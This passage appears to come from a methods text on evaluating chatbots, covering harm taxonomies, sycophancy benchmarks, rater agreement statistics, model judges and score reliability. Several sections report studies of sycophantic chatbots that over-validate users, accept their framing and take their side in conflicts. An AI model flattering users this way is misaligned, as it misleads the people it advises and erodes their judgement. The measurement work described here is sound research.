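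Many versions of speech act theory define the illocution by what the speaker intends, which is awkward if the speaker is a chatbot. Corvi and colleagues do not want to attribute intentions to software, so they define the act by *uptake*, meaning how a human hearer would understand the sentence given the conventions of the language. Under this definition, a chatbot can demean a customer even if it has no intentions.

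### Stereotyping, demeaning and erasure

In this framework, the harm is a perlocutionary effect. The sentence helps to entrench a harmful *social hierarchy*, an arrangement that gives some people or groups more power, status or resources than others. Stereotyping, demeaning and erasure are illocutionary acts that have this effect. Raters can look for these acts in a chatbot's replies, but they can't tell from a transcript whether a hierarchy has become more entrenched.

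Corvi and colleagues tell the three acts apart using two "evaluative lenses" borrowed from linguistic anthropology. The first, *similarity/difference*, concerns whom the sentence presents as alike and whom as different. The second, *authenticity/inauthenticity*, concerns whether the sentence treats some characteristic as a mark of who really belongs to a group.

- A *stereotyping* act presents the members of a group as similar to each other and different from others, and treats the characteristic in question as a sign of real membership.
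- A *demeaning* act disempowers a group, or a person as a member of it, by presenting the group as different from others. It often implies that the members are all alike, but it does not make the characteristic a test of membership.
- An *erasing* act disempowers a group by ignoring differences that matter, so that a hierarchy looks simpler or more uniform than it is.

If the customer-service chatbot writes, "Older people prefer to phone rather than type," it is stereotyping, even though nothing in the sentence is rude. The sentence implies that older people are alike and different from younger ones. It also treats phoning as part of being old, so a 75-year-old who types becomes an exception who is "young for her age".

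Suppose the model writes, "Disabled travelers are so brave." This again sets a group apart and treats its members as alike. But bravery is not a test of whether somebody is really disabled, so the act is demeaning. The taxonomy's pattern for this is glorifying a group by reducing it to a flattering trait. That pattern would cover "inspirational", which is missing from the shorter list of five patterns in the four-level framework's example.

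A third reply might be, "We don't need a text line for deaf customers, because everyone can call us." This is an erasing act because it assumes too much similarity between customers' needs.

A sentiment score, which rates how positive or negative a text is, would probably be neutral for the first reply and positive for the second. A toxicity score, which estimates how rude or abusive a text is, would probably be low for all three. These scores can also flag harmless text. "Gay people may experience discrimination at work" contains a negative word next to the name of a group, but Corvi and colleagues do not count it as harmful because it mentions a hierarchy without endorsing it. A company that filtered out such sentences could end up with a chatbot that refuses to discuss discrimination.

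The full taxonomy divides the three acts into 36 patterns, such as equating a group with babies or denying that it exists. Using it can change how a sentence is labeled. Corvi and colleagues reexamined several sentences from FairPrism, a dataset of 5,000 prompts and AI-generated responses that human raters had labeled for stereotyping and demeaning. In one, a man says he looks at women as he looks at Ferraris, admiring them but knowing he'll never get one. FairPrism's makers did not count this as stereotyping or demeaning. Under the taxonomy it is both, because it treats being unobtainable as part of women's nature and treats women as objects.

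FairPrism treats "Sally is terrible at math" as a weaker form of stereotyping than "Women are terrible at math". Corvi and colleagues count it only as harm to an individual, because the sentence does not connect Sally's ability at math to her gender. This is reasonable for a single sentence. But if a chatbot regularly wrote that Sally was bad at math and Tom was good at it, the replies together would form a stereotype that a rater who saw one reply at a time could not find. Corvi and colleagues acknowledge that their approach looks for occurrences of an act, not differences in how often something happens. To find those differences, a team would still need a test suite that varies the names.

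### Doubts about the taxonomy

Corvi and colleagues expect their patterns to reduce disagreement between raters, but they did not test this. FairPrism's raters often disagreed about "Keep your daughters locked up!", which is an instruction and fits poorly into definitions written for descriptions. The taxonomy has patterns for instructions and threats, so raters would at least know where to put it. But 36 patterns are a lot to keep in mind, and the authenticity lens requires a subtle judgement. Corvi and colleagues also give inspirational portrayals of disabled people as an example of stereotyping through glorification, while their table lists glorifying under demeaning. One sentence can be both, but raters would need a rule for when to apply each label. A simple first test would be to have two groups label the same replies, one with the short definitions and one with the patterns, and compare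 their inter-rater agreement.

It is also unclear how well the taxonomy works in other languages. Its patterns describe acts rather than words, so they should transfer better than a list of slurs. But the example sentences are all in English, and conventions for being indirect, respectful or insulting differ between languages. A form of address that is friendly in one language can be condescending in another. Corvi and colleagues expect some hierarchies and groups to need additional patterns.

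The most contestable part is the account of social hierarchy. Corvi and colleagues note that one could call every social hierarchy harmful, and they cite several rival theories of power. Their own position affects what counts as harm in practice. For example, one of the erasing patterns is advocating the same treatment for everyone, as in a statement that some group "shouldn't get special treatment". Many people would defend equal treatment as fair, while others would reply that treating people with different needs identically is unfair. If a chatbot summarizes the argument for equal treatment in a debate about university admissions, a team using this pattern might count the summary as a harm. Linguistics can help the team recognize the act, but whether the act is wrong is a political question on which raters will probably disagree.

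Counting demeaning acts also does not show how much harm they do. Corvi and colleagues hold that entrenchment happens when the system produces the sentence, but this is a theoretical claim that such a count does not test. Chien and Danks, whose 2024 taxonomy Corvi and colleagues discuss, instead define representational harms by their effects on people's thoughts and feelings. Measuring those effects requires studying people, and two sentences that perform the same act may do very different amounts of harm.

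### Flattery and face

A theory of conversation has also shaped a metric for *sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to agree with users or flatter them too much. Early tests used questions with known answers and checked whether the model abandoned a correct answer when the user disagreed. This doesn't work for most personal advice, because there is no known answer to check against. For example, when a user asked whether he was wrong to pretend to his girlfriend of two years that he was broke, GPT-4o told him that he seemed to have a genuine desire to understand the relationship, which sounds like flattery.

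In 1955, the sociologist Erving Goffman used the word *face* for the image of themselves that people want others to accept. In the 1970s and 80s, the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson based a theory of politeness on this idea. They distinguished *positive face*, the wish to be approved of, from *negative face*, the wish not to be imposed on. "Great draft, maybe just look at the ending?" protects both, because it praises the writer and avoids giving an order.

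Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, a benchmark first released in 2025, define *social sycophancy* as preserving the user's face too much. They measure four forms of it:

- *validation*, or affirming the user's feelings and perspective
- *indirectness*, or hedging when clear guidance is possible
- *framing*, or accepting the user's assumptions without question
- *moral sycophancy*, or taking the user's side in a conflict whichever side that is

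A model judge, GPT-4o, marks whether each of the first three is present in a reply. If $s_d$ is 1 when form $d$ is present and 0 when it is absent, the score of model $m$ on a set of prompts $P$ is

$$S_d=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\Big(s_d\big(m(p)\big)-s_d\big(h(p)\big)\Big),$$

where $m(p)$ is the model's reply and $h(p)$ a human one. A score of 0 means that the model preserves face as often as people do. Moral sycophancy needs no human reply. The researchers took posts from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault, and had GPT-4o retell each story from the other party's point of view. If the model tells both narrators that they are not at fault, it counts as morally sycophantic.

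The table gives averages for 11 models, tested between March and September 2025.

| Prompts | Number | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended requests for advice | 3,027 | Human replies | Validation 72% against 22%, indirectness 84% against 21%, accepted framing 88% against 60% |
| Posts whose author the forum found at fault | 2,000 | Top-voted comments | Models preserved face 46 percentage points more often |
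| Statements with a doubtful assumption | 3,777 | An assumed rate of 50% | Models left the assumption unchallenged in 86% of cases |
| Conflicts told from both sides | 1,591 pairs | No comparison needed | Models cleared both narrators in 48% of pairs |

The models differed widely around the last average. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash cleared both narrators in 15 percent of pairs, and Llama-3-8B did so in 68 percent. The results also differ from those of tests with right and wrong answers. In one such earlier benchmark, Gemini was more sycophantic than GPT-4o, while Cheng and colleagues found the reverse. Comparing models therefore requires specifying which kind of sycophancy is meant. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a later survey of experts, describes sycophancy in its title as "a fragmented construct".

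### Does ELEPHANT measure sycophancy?

The theory of face was useful because it connected hedging and silent acceptance of a bad premise with praise, a link that would otherwise have been hard to see. The metric departs from the theory at some points, however. Cheng and colleagues classify the avoidance of correction under negative face, whereas Brown and Levinson listed criticism and disagreement among the threats to positive face. This difference matters little for the scores because the benchmark reports each form separately.

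The word "excessive" is a bigger difficulty because the judge only marks whether a reply preserves face, so what counts as too much depends on the human comparison. Top-voted comments by strangers on a forum for assigning blame may be blunter than what a friend would say, which would make the models look worse. A critic quoted by the blog Simanaitis Says (2026) raised a similar objection to the human baselines in a related study, and added that people are probably sycophantic too. Cheng and colleagues call the forum's judgements a pragmatic baseline, and concede that the data are in English and reflect mostly Western norms, and that critics have called the theories of face they use ethnocentric.

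The moral test avoids the human baseline, but it depends on pairs of posts that should differ only in who tells the story. As with StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, the paired versions can differ in unintended ways. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026) reports on a five-week student project in which 52 percent of the retold posts had lost important details. When Wang kept only the faithful retellings, the measured rate of sycophancy fell by 13 percentage points but remained substantial, so poor rewriting explains only part of the result.

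The benchmark also forces a choice between "at fault" and "not at fault". A model that finds no serious wrongdoing by either party has to clear both, and the benchmark then counts this lenient but consistent judgement as flattery. A third option, that nobody is at fault, would help to distinguish such leniency from flattery.

Psychologists have questioned the four forms themselves. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) object that the categories in ELEPHANT's first version came from theory, and that nobody had checked whether people perceive them as distinct. Across three studies, 877 people read conversations with chatbots and rated them on statements such as "Showed excessive flattery". The ratings suggested three related factors, which the researchers named uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Hedging was one of the nine qualities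 they started with, but none of the eight statements in the final scale is about it.

This does not refute ELEPHANT, since politeness may keep readers from noticing that advice is vague, and a metric based on their impressions would then miss it too. In the study's two later samples, chatbots that seemed more sycophantic also seemed more empathic, with correlations of .32 and .24, but obsequiousness had almost no correlation with empathy. A team that wants to reduce flattery without making its chatbot cold would do well to score flattery and warmth separately.

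Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, repeated two of ELEPHANT's tests on newer models, comparing the programming interface that researchers normally use with the apps and websites that the public uses. Pooled over the four forms of sycophancy, ChatGPT's rate was 81.6 percent in the consumer version and 63.6 percent through the programming interface. Claude and Gemini were also more sycophantic in their consumer versions. DeepSeek was less so, mostly because its rate of moral sycophancy was 43 percent there and 82.3 percent through the programming interface. Sycophancy therefore persists in newer models, but a score from one version may be a poor guide to another. Klem and Peters also warn that some of the measures may be too broad, since validation and gentle criticism can be ordinary kindness.

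There is some evidence about the effects of sycophantic replies. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 participants and found that a single interaction with a sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to take responsibility in a conflict. In Austin's terms, they measured perlocution, and their result is a reason to care about sycophancy beyond its being irritating. Testing whether replies that demean or erase people entrench a hierarchy would take similar experiments, probably over a much longer period.

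## Human and model raters

ELEPHANT's scores depend on what GPT-4o labels as validation or hedging, and the chatbot team's score depends on what three people label as demeaning. Raters are part of the measurement instrument, so a team has to test them too. Teams usually test whether human raters agree with each other, or whether a model's ratings match people's.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two raters label the same 100 replies. Both call 10 of them harmful and 80 not harmful. Each rater also flags five replies that the other does not. They agree on 90 percent of the replies, but most replies are harmless, and two people who each flagged 15 replies at random would agree on 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.85, or 74.5 percent. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the raters cover. If $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ the agreement expected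 by chance,

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}=\frac{0.90-0.745}{1-0.745}\approx 0.61.$$

The Brennan–Prediger kappa in Bean and colleagues' review has the same form but assumes that raters who guess use every label equally often. This kappa would be 0.80 here.

Cohen's kappa depends heavily on how common each label is. If the raters agreed on only one harmful reply and on 89 harmless ones, and split the other ten as before, raw agreement would still be 90 percent but kappa would be 0.11. A low kappa can therefore mean that the sample contained too few harmful replies to test the raters properly. Adding replies that are likely to be harmful improves the test.

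Many scales have more than two steps, and *weighted kappa* counts small disagreements on them less than large ones. In the common quadratic version, a gap of four points on a five-point scale counts 16 times as much as a gap of one. *Krippendorff's alpha* compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. It works for any number of raters and when some ratings are missing. The chatbot team's three raters all agreed on 88 percent of the replies, but their alpha is only about 0.51.

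These statistics do not show why raters differ. One common reason is *severity*, since some raters are simply stricter than others. Psychometricians estimate it with the many-facet Rasch model, a relative of item response theory, which Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied to nine language models that rated hate speech on social media. Each comment $n$ received answers to ten questions, such as whether it was insulting or called for violence. The model describes the odds that rater $j$ gives answer $k$ to question $i$ instead of the next milder answer:

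$$\ln\frac{P(\text{answer }k)}{P(\text{answer }k-1)}=h_n-(q_i+s_j+t_k).$$

Here $h_n$ is how hateful the comment is, $q_i$ is how much hatefulness the question requires, $s_j$ is how much this rater requires before choosing the more hateful answer, and $t_k$ is the threshold between the two answers. Because the terms are additive, a team can estimate the rater's severity, $s_j$, and remove its effect from the comment's score.

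The language models ranked the comments much as people did, with a correlation of 0.916, but they had a much higher threshold than people for saying that a comment dehumanized a group or called for violence or genocide. The models agreed well with each other on the violence question, with an alpha of 0.758, but the steps between its five answers were out of order, which suggests that the scale had more steps than the models could use properly. The agreement figure alone would not have revealed either problem.

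Severity can also drift over time. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people use AI, describes how educational testing treats an automated rater as one more rater, so its makers must show its agreement, severity and fairness.

### Experts, crowds and models on empathy

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compares how experts, crowdworkers and language models rate empathy, which has no answer key. It uses 200 text conversations in which one person describes a problem and another offers support, 50 from each of four datasets. Each dataset has its own framework for judging empathy, and the four frameworks contain 21 questions in total. Three communication experts gave 3,150 annotations, crowdworkers gave 2,844, and three language models gave 3,150. The models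 gave similar ratings, so the main comparisons use only one of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Framework | Main field | What raters judge | Mean agreement between experts (weighted kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic Dialogues | Language processing | Empathy, relevance and fluency, with one question each | 0.41 |
| EPITOME | Language processing | Whether the reply expresses warmth, explores the problem and communicates understanding | 0.46 |
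| Perceived Empathy | Psychology | Nine qualities, such as how far the reply would make the person feel understood | 0.60 |
| Lend an Ear | Communication studies | Six behaviors, such as giving unsolicited advice or dismissing emotions | 0.55 |

The detailed results for pairs of experts average about 0.55 for EPITOME, so the reported 0.46 may be an error. Across all 21 questions, median agreement was 0.58 between experts, 0.60 between the model and the experts, and 0.33 between the crowd and the experts. The discussion gives the last figure as 0.20, but the detailed results support 0.33. The same questions tended to be difficult for both the model and the experts.

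The experts agreed most about behavior they could see. Their median agreement was 0.77 on whether a reply gave practical advice and 0.76 on whether it explored the person's experiences, but only 0.29 on whether it communicated an understanding of those experiences. A rater can point to the sentence that gives advice or asks a question, but to judge understanding they have to guess from the transcript what the writer intended and how the reader felt.

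This explanation doesn't fit every question. Fluency is visible, yet agreement on it was only 0.28, possibly because most replies were fluent and kappa can be low when ratings vary little. The experts' agreement reached 0.60 on whether a reply would make someone feel understood, even though that has to be inferred. They may have been agreeing on a general impression. For eight of the nine Perceived Empathy questions, an expert's other ratings predicted over 90 percent of the variation in the answers, so the nine questions probably measure far fewer than nine things.

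Crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. When one supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different...", the experts marked the reply as dismissive. One crowdworker agreed, but another thought it validated the person's emotions, a third thought it encouraged them to say more, and a fourth thought it showed understanding.

On six of the nine Perceived Empathy questions, crowdworkers' ratings were closer than experts' to those of the people who had asked for support, with a median agreement of 0.33 against 0.11. Kumar and colleagues warn that crowdworkers and support seekers may agree only because both rate generously. A team still has reason to prefer experts if it defines empathy as a communication skill. To find out whether people felt understood, a team should ask those people.

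The three experts were co-authors of the study, and one had trained with another, which may have raised their agreement. But they received only brief instructions, whereas communication researchers normally practice together until their ratings match. Kumar and colleagues therefore regard the experts' agreement figures as a lower bound.

Expert agreement varied just as widely in *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026), a study of emotional support. GPT-5.6 answered about 3,000 Reddit posts in its default style, as a friend and as a therapist. Two clinically trained raters then labeled 60 of the replies for three kinds of behavior. Ordinary participants labeled them too, and the last column shows how often their majority vote found behavior that both experts had found.

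| Behavior | Meaning | Agreement between experts (weighted kappa) | Found by ordinary participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothe | Comforts the person and calms strong feelings | 0.80 | 86% |
| Reframe | Offers another way to see the situation | 0.69 | 67% |
| Endorse | Agrees with the person's account of causes or blame | 0.40 | 60% |

A warm reply can easily both soothe ("That sounds painful") and endorse ("he never respected you"). The friend persona endorsed more and reframed less than the therapist persona, but participants rated the two about equally helpful. A company relying on helpfulness ratings would probably miss this form of sycophancy. The endorsement figures are rough, however. With two experts and 60 replies, the 95 percent interval around 0.40 runs from 0.04 to 0.64, and the 60 percent represents 18 of 30 cases.

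### When a judge seems to beat people

In Chi and colleagues' study, two model judges agreed with the experts' average on endorsement at 0.63 and 0.65, while the experts agreed with each other at 0.40. Chi and colleagues warn that this does not mean the judges are better than the experts, because averaging removes some of each expert's error.

Suppose every reply has a correct label, and each of three people independently gives it 80 percent of the time. Any two of them agree on 68 percent of replies. Their majority vote is correct 89.6 percent of the time, so a fourth rater who is also right 80 percent of the time agrees with it on about 74 percent. The fourth rater seems better than the others only because they are compared with each other, while the fourth is compared with the more accurate majority vote. Kumar and colleagues' figures of 0.60 and 0.58 have the same problem, since they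 compared the model with the median of three experts and each expert with one other. The model may be somewhat further from expert level than the figures suggest.

The fairer test is to hold out one human rater at a time and compare that person with the rest of the panel, in the same way as the judge. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, did this for three software benchmarks, in which people had rated code summaries, messages explaining code changes, and the readability of code. On all three, the best judge from the original study did worse overall than the held-out humans. Three newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, did not consistently improve on it.

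He and colleagues also found that comparing a model judge with a human panel only on contested items can mislead. If researchers choose items because the panel disagreed on them, the panel's agreement on those items will necessarily be low, while the judge's ratings played no part in the choice. On contested code summaries, GPT-4-turbo seemed to beat people at judging whether the content was adequate, but when He and colleagues put a held-out human in the judge's place, that person also seemed to beat the panel.

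### Agreeing on the wrong thing

Even a fair comparison tests only whether the judge matches the raters. If its instructions describe the wrong construct, a judge can follow them reliably and still produce a misleading score. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) gives an example. Three AI agents planned a trip together, and Rodrigues gave the booking agent the wrong destination. A model judge then compared the agents' messages with six facts about the trip and flagged every fact that a message contradicted. On average, it flagged 28.9 percent of the facts when the agents worked separately and 55.4 percent when they could read each other's messages, so it looked as if the error had spread.

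But a message such as "the booking record lists Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona" also counted as a hallucination, although its writer had caught the mistake. Rodrigues had three judges from different companies relabel 1,832 messages, separating wrong facts that an agent asserted from those it attributed to someone else. The share with asserted errors was 12.5 percent when the agents worked separately and 10.4 percent when they shared messages, a difference that could be due to chance. By majority vote, the judges found that 49 of the 50 relevant messages from the other two agents attributed the wrong destination to someone else, and none asserted it.

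The original judge was fairly reliable. When Rodrigues followed the same rule and counted every mention of a wrong fact, the new labels agreed with the old ones at a kappa of 0.708. The rule was the problem, because it counted a mention even when the agent was correcting the error. In Austin's terms, the judge scored the words and ignored the act of correcting. Linguists had already drawn this distinction in FactBank, a dataset of annotated text that records who presents each event as a fact. More data would not have fixed the metric, because agents that read each other's messages have more errors to report. A team that used the score to choose between designs would favor agents that don't report each other's mistakes.

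Rodrigues withdrew an earlier claim that sharing messages had spread the error. The new result comes from only ten trials with shared messages, and people have not yet checked the labels. In later trials judged by Claude models, asserted errors fell slightly when both judges had to find an error for it to count, and rose slightly when one judge was enough.

A judge can also reach the expected label by a shortcut. Pita (2026), in *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?*, cites a study in which ChatGPT and human raters estimated romantic attraction from transcripts of speed dates. Their estimates correlated with each other at 0.21 to 0.35, but only at about 0.12 with whether the couple exchanged contact details. Both ChatGPT and the human raters treated negative words as signs of rejection, although in these conversations such words were a weak sign of attraction. In another study, four models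 coded interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts. On 10 of the 19 codes, the best model's errors varied with who was speaking, enough to suggest relationships that were not in the interviews.

As a remedy, Pita proposes *grain calibration*, which splits a construct into yes-or-no questions, requires a quotation from the text for each answer, and combines the answers by an explicit rule. To find moral concern about suffering, the judge would answer separately whether the text mentions suffering, whether someone's welfare is at stake, and whether the writer takes a stance on it. This is close to applying a systematized concept one sign at a time. The separate answers would show whether the label depended on the word "suffering" alone. Pita has not yet demonstrated the method. The weights in the rule also come from human labels, so a mistake that people and the model share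 could go uncorrected unless a researcher notices that the weights make no theoretical sense.

A third kind of evidence is whether a judge's scores are consistent with one another. *Construct Validity of AI-Administered Cognitive Assessment* (Doleh, Somers and Chinnam, 2026) tested an instrument in which a model judge scores AI responses on nine dimensions, such as content quality and control of hallucinations. The judge gives six scores per dimension, 54 in all. *Cronbach's alpha* measures how closely the six scores rise and fall together, not whether raters agree. After seven rounds of revision, alpha ranged from 0.770 to 0.922 across the nine dimensions, above the usual minimum of 0.70. All but one of the 54 items were also sufficiently related to the factor they were meant to measure.

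In an early version, the tool-use dimension had an acceptable alpha of 0.758, but it penalized responses for not using tools even when the researchers had withheld all tools. All six scores contained the same error, so their consistency was little evidence that they were accurate. Doleh and colleagues found the fault by comparing conditions with and without tools, and rewrote the items.

Doleh and colleagues call the final instrument fit for purpose, with caveats, but their evidence is mostly internal. All nine dimensions missed the target on a common index of how well a single factor explains each dimension's six scores. They attribute this to a known weakness of the index in small statistical models, but that weakness matters most in small samples, and theirs had 1,774 responses. DeepSeek-Chat V3 did all the scoring, and its overall judgment of a response could by itself make the six scores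 rise and fall together. They did not compare its scores with those of human raters. Asking experts to score a sample of the responses, some with planted faults, would test the instrument more directly.

### Is disagreement error?

Judging ratings by any agreement statistic assumes that raters should agree, and not everyone accepts this. Classical psychometrics describes a rating $X$ as a true score plus an error, $X=T+E$. If the errors are independent, averaging reduces them, and the mean of four raters has about half the typical error of one. Most annotation projects follow the same logic. They train raters, rewrite the guidelines until agreement improves, and keep only the majority label or the median.

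The best argument for this practice is that raters get tired and misread instructions, and a team that treats every odd label as a difference of opinion cannot find these mistakes. A metric also needs one definition. If the chatbot team has defined demeaning text by five patterns, a rater who judges by personal taste is measuring something else.

Researchers in language processing who call themselves *perspectivists* reply that averaging cancels only independent errors. Suppose three in ten customers, mostly people whom strangers often take for foreigners, hear "Your English is very good" as a slight. A majority vote will label the sentence harmless, and adding a thousand raters from the same population would only make that result more certain. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) lists the silencing of minority opinions as one reason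 to keep individual labels, and cites work in which keeping them improved the detection of hate speech and irony.

Perspectivists publish every rater's labels. Many also train models to predict a particular rater's response or the distribution of labels, as *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) describes. They test these predictions against individual labels instead of a single correct label.

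How much of the disagreement between raters is error depends on the task. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites a finding that raters disagreed on over 30 percent of the examples in two datasets of people's preferences between AI responses, and that error alone explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. Taste matters a great deal in such data, so the share of error could well be higher where raters only have to spot advice. But *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (2026) notes that disagreement also appears in supposedly objective tasks, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

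Researchers can sometimes distinguish labeling errors from genuine disagreement by asking annotators about their labels. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), annotators explained their labels and later judged whether the explanations, including their own, made sense. A label is probably a mistake if the annotator who chose it no longer defends it.

Some apparent disagreement comes from the answer format. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, point out that a rater may find both "yes" and "no" reasonable but have to pick one. If such raters usually pick "no" and the model judge picks "yes", they seem to disagree even though they hold the same view. Guerdan and colleagues propose letting raters select every answer they find reasonable. They tested five commercial models as judges of toxicity, and the one that standard validation favored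 performed 34 percent worse than the one their method selected.

The right treatment depends on why the raters differ.

| Why raters differ | How a team could tell | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| One of them made a slip | The rater changes the label on a second look | Correct it, or average over more raters |
| One of them is stricter | The gap is about the same on every item | Adjust for severity |
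| The guidelines do not cover the case | Raters give different accounts of the rule | Revise the definition |
| They understand the reply differently | Each rater repeats the label and can explain it | Keep the labels and report how they are distributed |
| Several answers seem reasonable | Raters would accept more than one | Let them select more than one |

The classical view is right about disagreements that arise because raters make mistakes or differ in strictness, and about questions that the definition settles, such as whether a reply compares someone to an animal. When the claim is about how different people receive a reply, their differences are part of what the team wants to measure, so the perspectivists are right.

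Psychometricians and perspectivists use methods that overlap more than their dispute suggests. The many-facet Rasch model assumes that a strict rater is equally strict about everything. If one group of raters is strict only about comments on its own members, the model will fit badly. Sachdeva and Boudol treat bad fit as information about the raters, the items or the construct. A psychometrician would probably respond by revising the instrument, while a perspectivist would probably report the two groups separately.

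A team that keeps every label must still decide how many flags are enough. The chatbot team's score was 16, 7 or 4 percent depending on that cutoff. Guerdan and colleagues call the cutoff a policy choice, and whose flags should count is an ethical question. The team can publish all three scores, so that a reader who thinks one offended customer in three is too many can use the 16 percent figure.

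## Stability of model scores

A team can settle its definition, raters and cutoff and still get a different score the next time it tests the same chatbot. Classical test theory, which goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman's work in 1904, treats an observed score $X$ as a true score $T$ plus an error $E$, as in the model of a single rating above. The "true" score is only the average the chatbot would get if the team could repeat the test endlessly. Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores:

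$$\text{reliability}=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(T)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)}=1-\frac{\operatorname{Var}(E)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)}.$$

These are variances across test takers, so reliability depends on which models the team compares. Suppose the scores of twenty very different chatbots have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the errors have a standard deviation of 2 points. Reliability is then $1-4/25=0.84$. Among the best few chatbots, whose scores have a standard deviation of only 2.5 points, it is $1-4/6.25=0.36$. The test is as precise as before, but these chatbots' scores are too close together for it to rank them well.

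Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation Metrics*, made an early proposal to apply this theory to metrics for machine-written text. Low reliability also weakens any evidence of validity, because noise lowers the observed correlations. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) gives the example of a questionnaire with a reliability of 0.40, whose scores can't be expected to correlate above $\sqrt{0.40}\approx0.63$ with anything else, however strong the real relationship.

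### Three checks from psychology

Psychologists check reliability in several ways besides comparing raters. Three of them have rough counterparts for models.

| Check | With people | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Test-retest | The same people take the same test again | The same model gets the same prompts again, with the same settings |
| Alternate forms | People take two versions of the test | The model gets reworded prompts or a different answer format |
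| Internal consistency | Analysts check whether the items rank people similarly | Analysts check whether the items rank models similarly |

When people take a test twice, their scores may differ because they remember the first test or are in a different mood for the second. A model normally starts each conversation afresh, and its answers vary mainly because the software picks words partly at random. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in safety evaluation, distinguishes repeatability, which is tested by rerunning the same prompt, from robustness to changes in wording, order or settings. A model can do well on repeatability and badly on robustness.

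The usual statistic for internal consistency is Cronbach's alpha. For a test with $J$ items, where $Y_j$ is the score on item $j$ and $X$ the total,

$$\alpha=\frac{J}{J-1}\left(1-\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{J}\operatorname{Var}(Y_j)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)}\right).$$

If the items are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances and alpha is 0. If they rise and fall together, the total varies much more than that sum and alpha approaches 1.

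Cronbach's alpha depends on variances across test takers. In human studies the test takers are people, but with models it is less obvious what counts as one. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, found that some researchers treat a model as a population and others treat it as one individual. If one model answers as 100 personas, alpha depends on how the personas differ, and if 25 models take the test, it depends on how the models differ. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports alphas of 0.93 to 0.97, calculated from each model's average over repeated runs. A single run could be less consistent. Alpha cannot be calculated from one run of one model, because there is no variation between test takers.

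The same problem arises when a team computes alpha from a model judge's verdicts, treating the judged answers as the test takers. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 180 short answers against ten-point checklists, and it got 4.72 percent of the verdicts wrong. Alpha (in its version for yes-or-no items) was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones, so a perfect judge would have looked no more reliable. In simulations with the same error rate, Zhu raised alpha from 0.01 to 0.68 only by making the answers differ more in quality. To find out how good its judge is, a team needs correct labels to compare it with, or at least several judges or several wordings of the judge's instructions.

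### Splitting the error by source

Classical test theory puts all error into one term, while *generalizability theory* (Cronbach and others, 1972) divides it among sources. Suppose several model judges score several chatbots on the same messages, with a few versions of the prompt and repeated runs. The analysis estimates how much of the variation comes from lasting differences between chatbots, how much from items, prompts or judges that favor some chatbots over others, and how much from chance differences between runs. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using models as raters, explains how to use these estimates to decide how many prompts, judges and runs are needed. Averaging over more prompts reduces the error from prompts but doesn't correct a judge's bias.

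Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, applied the theory to benchmarks that use model judges. With $n_i$ items, $n_j$ judges and $n_r$ runs, the error variance that matters for comparing systems is

$$\frac{v_{\text{item}}}{n_i}+\frac{v_{\text{judge}}}{n_j}+\frac{v_{\text{combination}}}{n_i n_j}+\frac{v_{\text{chance}}}{n_i n_j n_r}.$$

Each $v$ is a variance. The first term comes from items that suit some systems better than others, the second from judges that favor some systems, the third from particular combinations of system, item and judge, and the last from chance. The second term does not depend on the number of items, because a judge that favors long replies will favor a wordy chatbot whether there are 50 items or 5,000.

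Anand analyzed 350,000 judgements. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot conversations, reliability with a single judge could not exceed 0.60, however many items the benchmark had. The usual minimum is 0.80. That analysis included three judges that few teams would choose, one of them deliberately weak. With only the six current judges, the limit rose to 0.798 on MT-Bench and above 0.80 on the other three sets of items. The limit was higher still, at 0.986, when judges picked the better of two replies instead of scoring each one. However, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its reply came first, so a team has to try both orders.

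Anand also estimated the smallest difference the benchmarks could reliably detect at their usual size. It was between 0.41 and 1.24 points on a scale from 0 to 5, while the median of 60 improvements in published papers was 0.28. These thresholds come from the wider panel of nine judges and would probably be lower with current judges.

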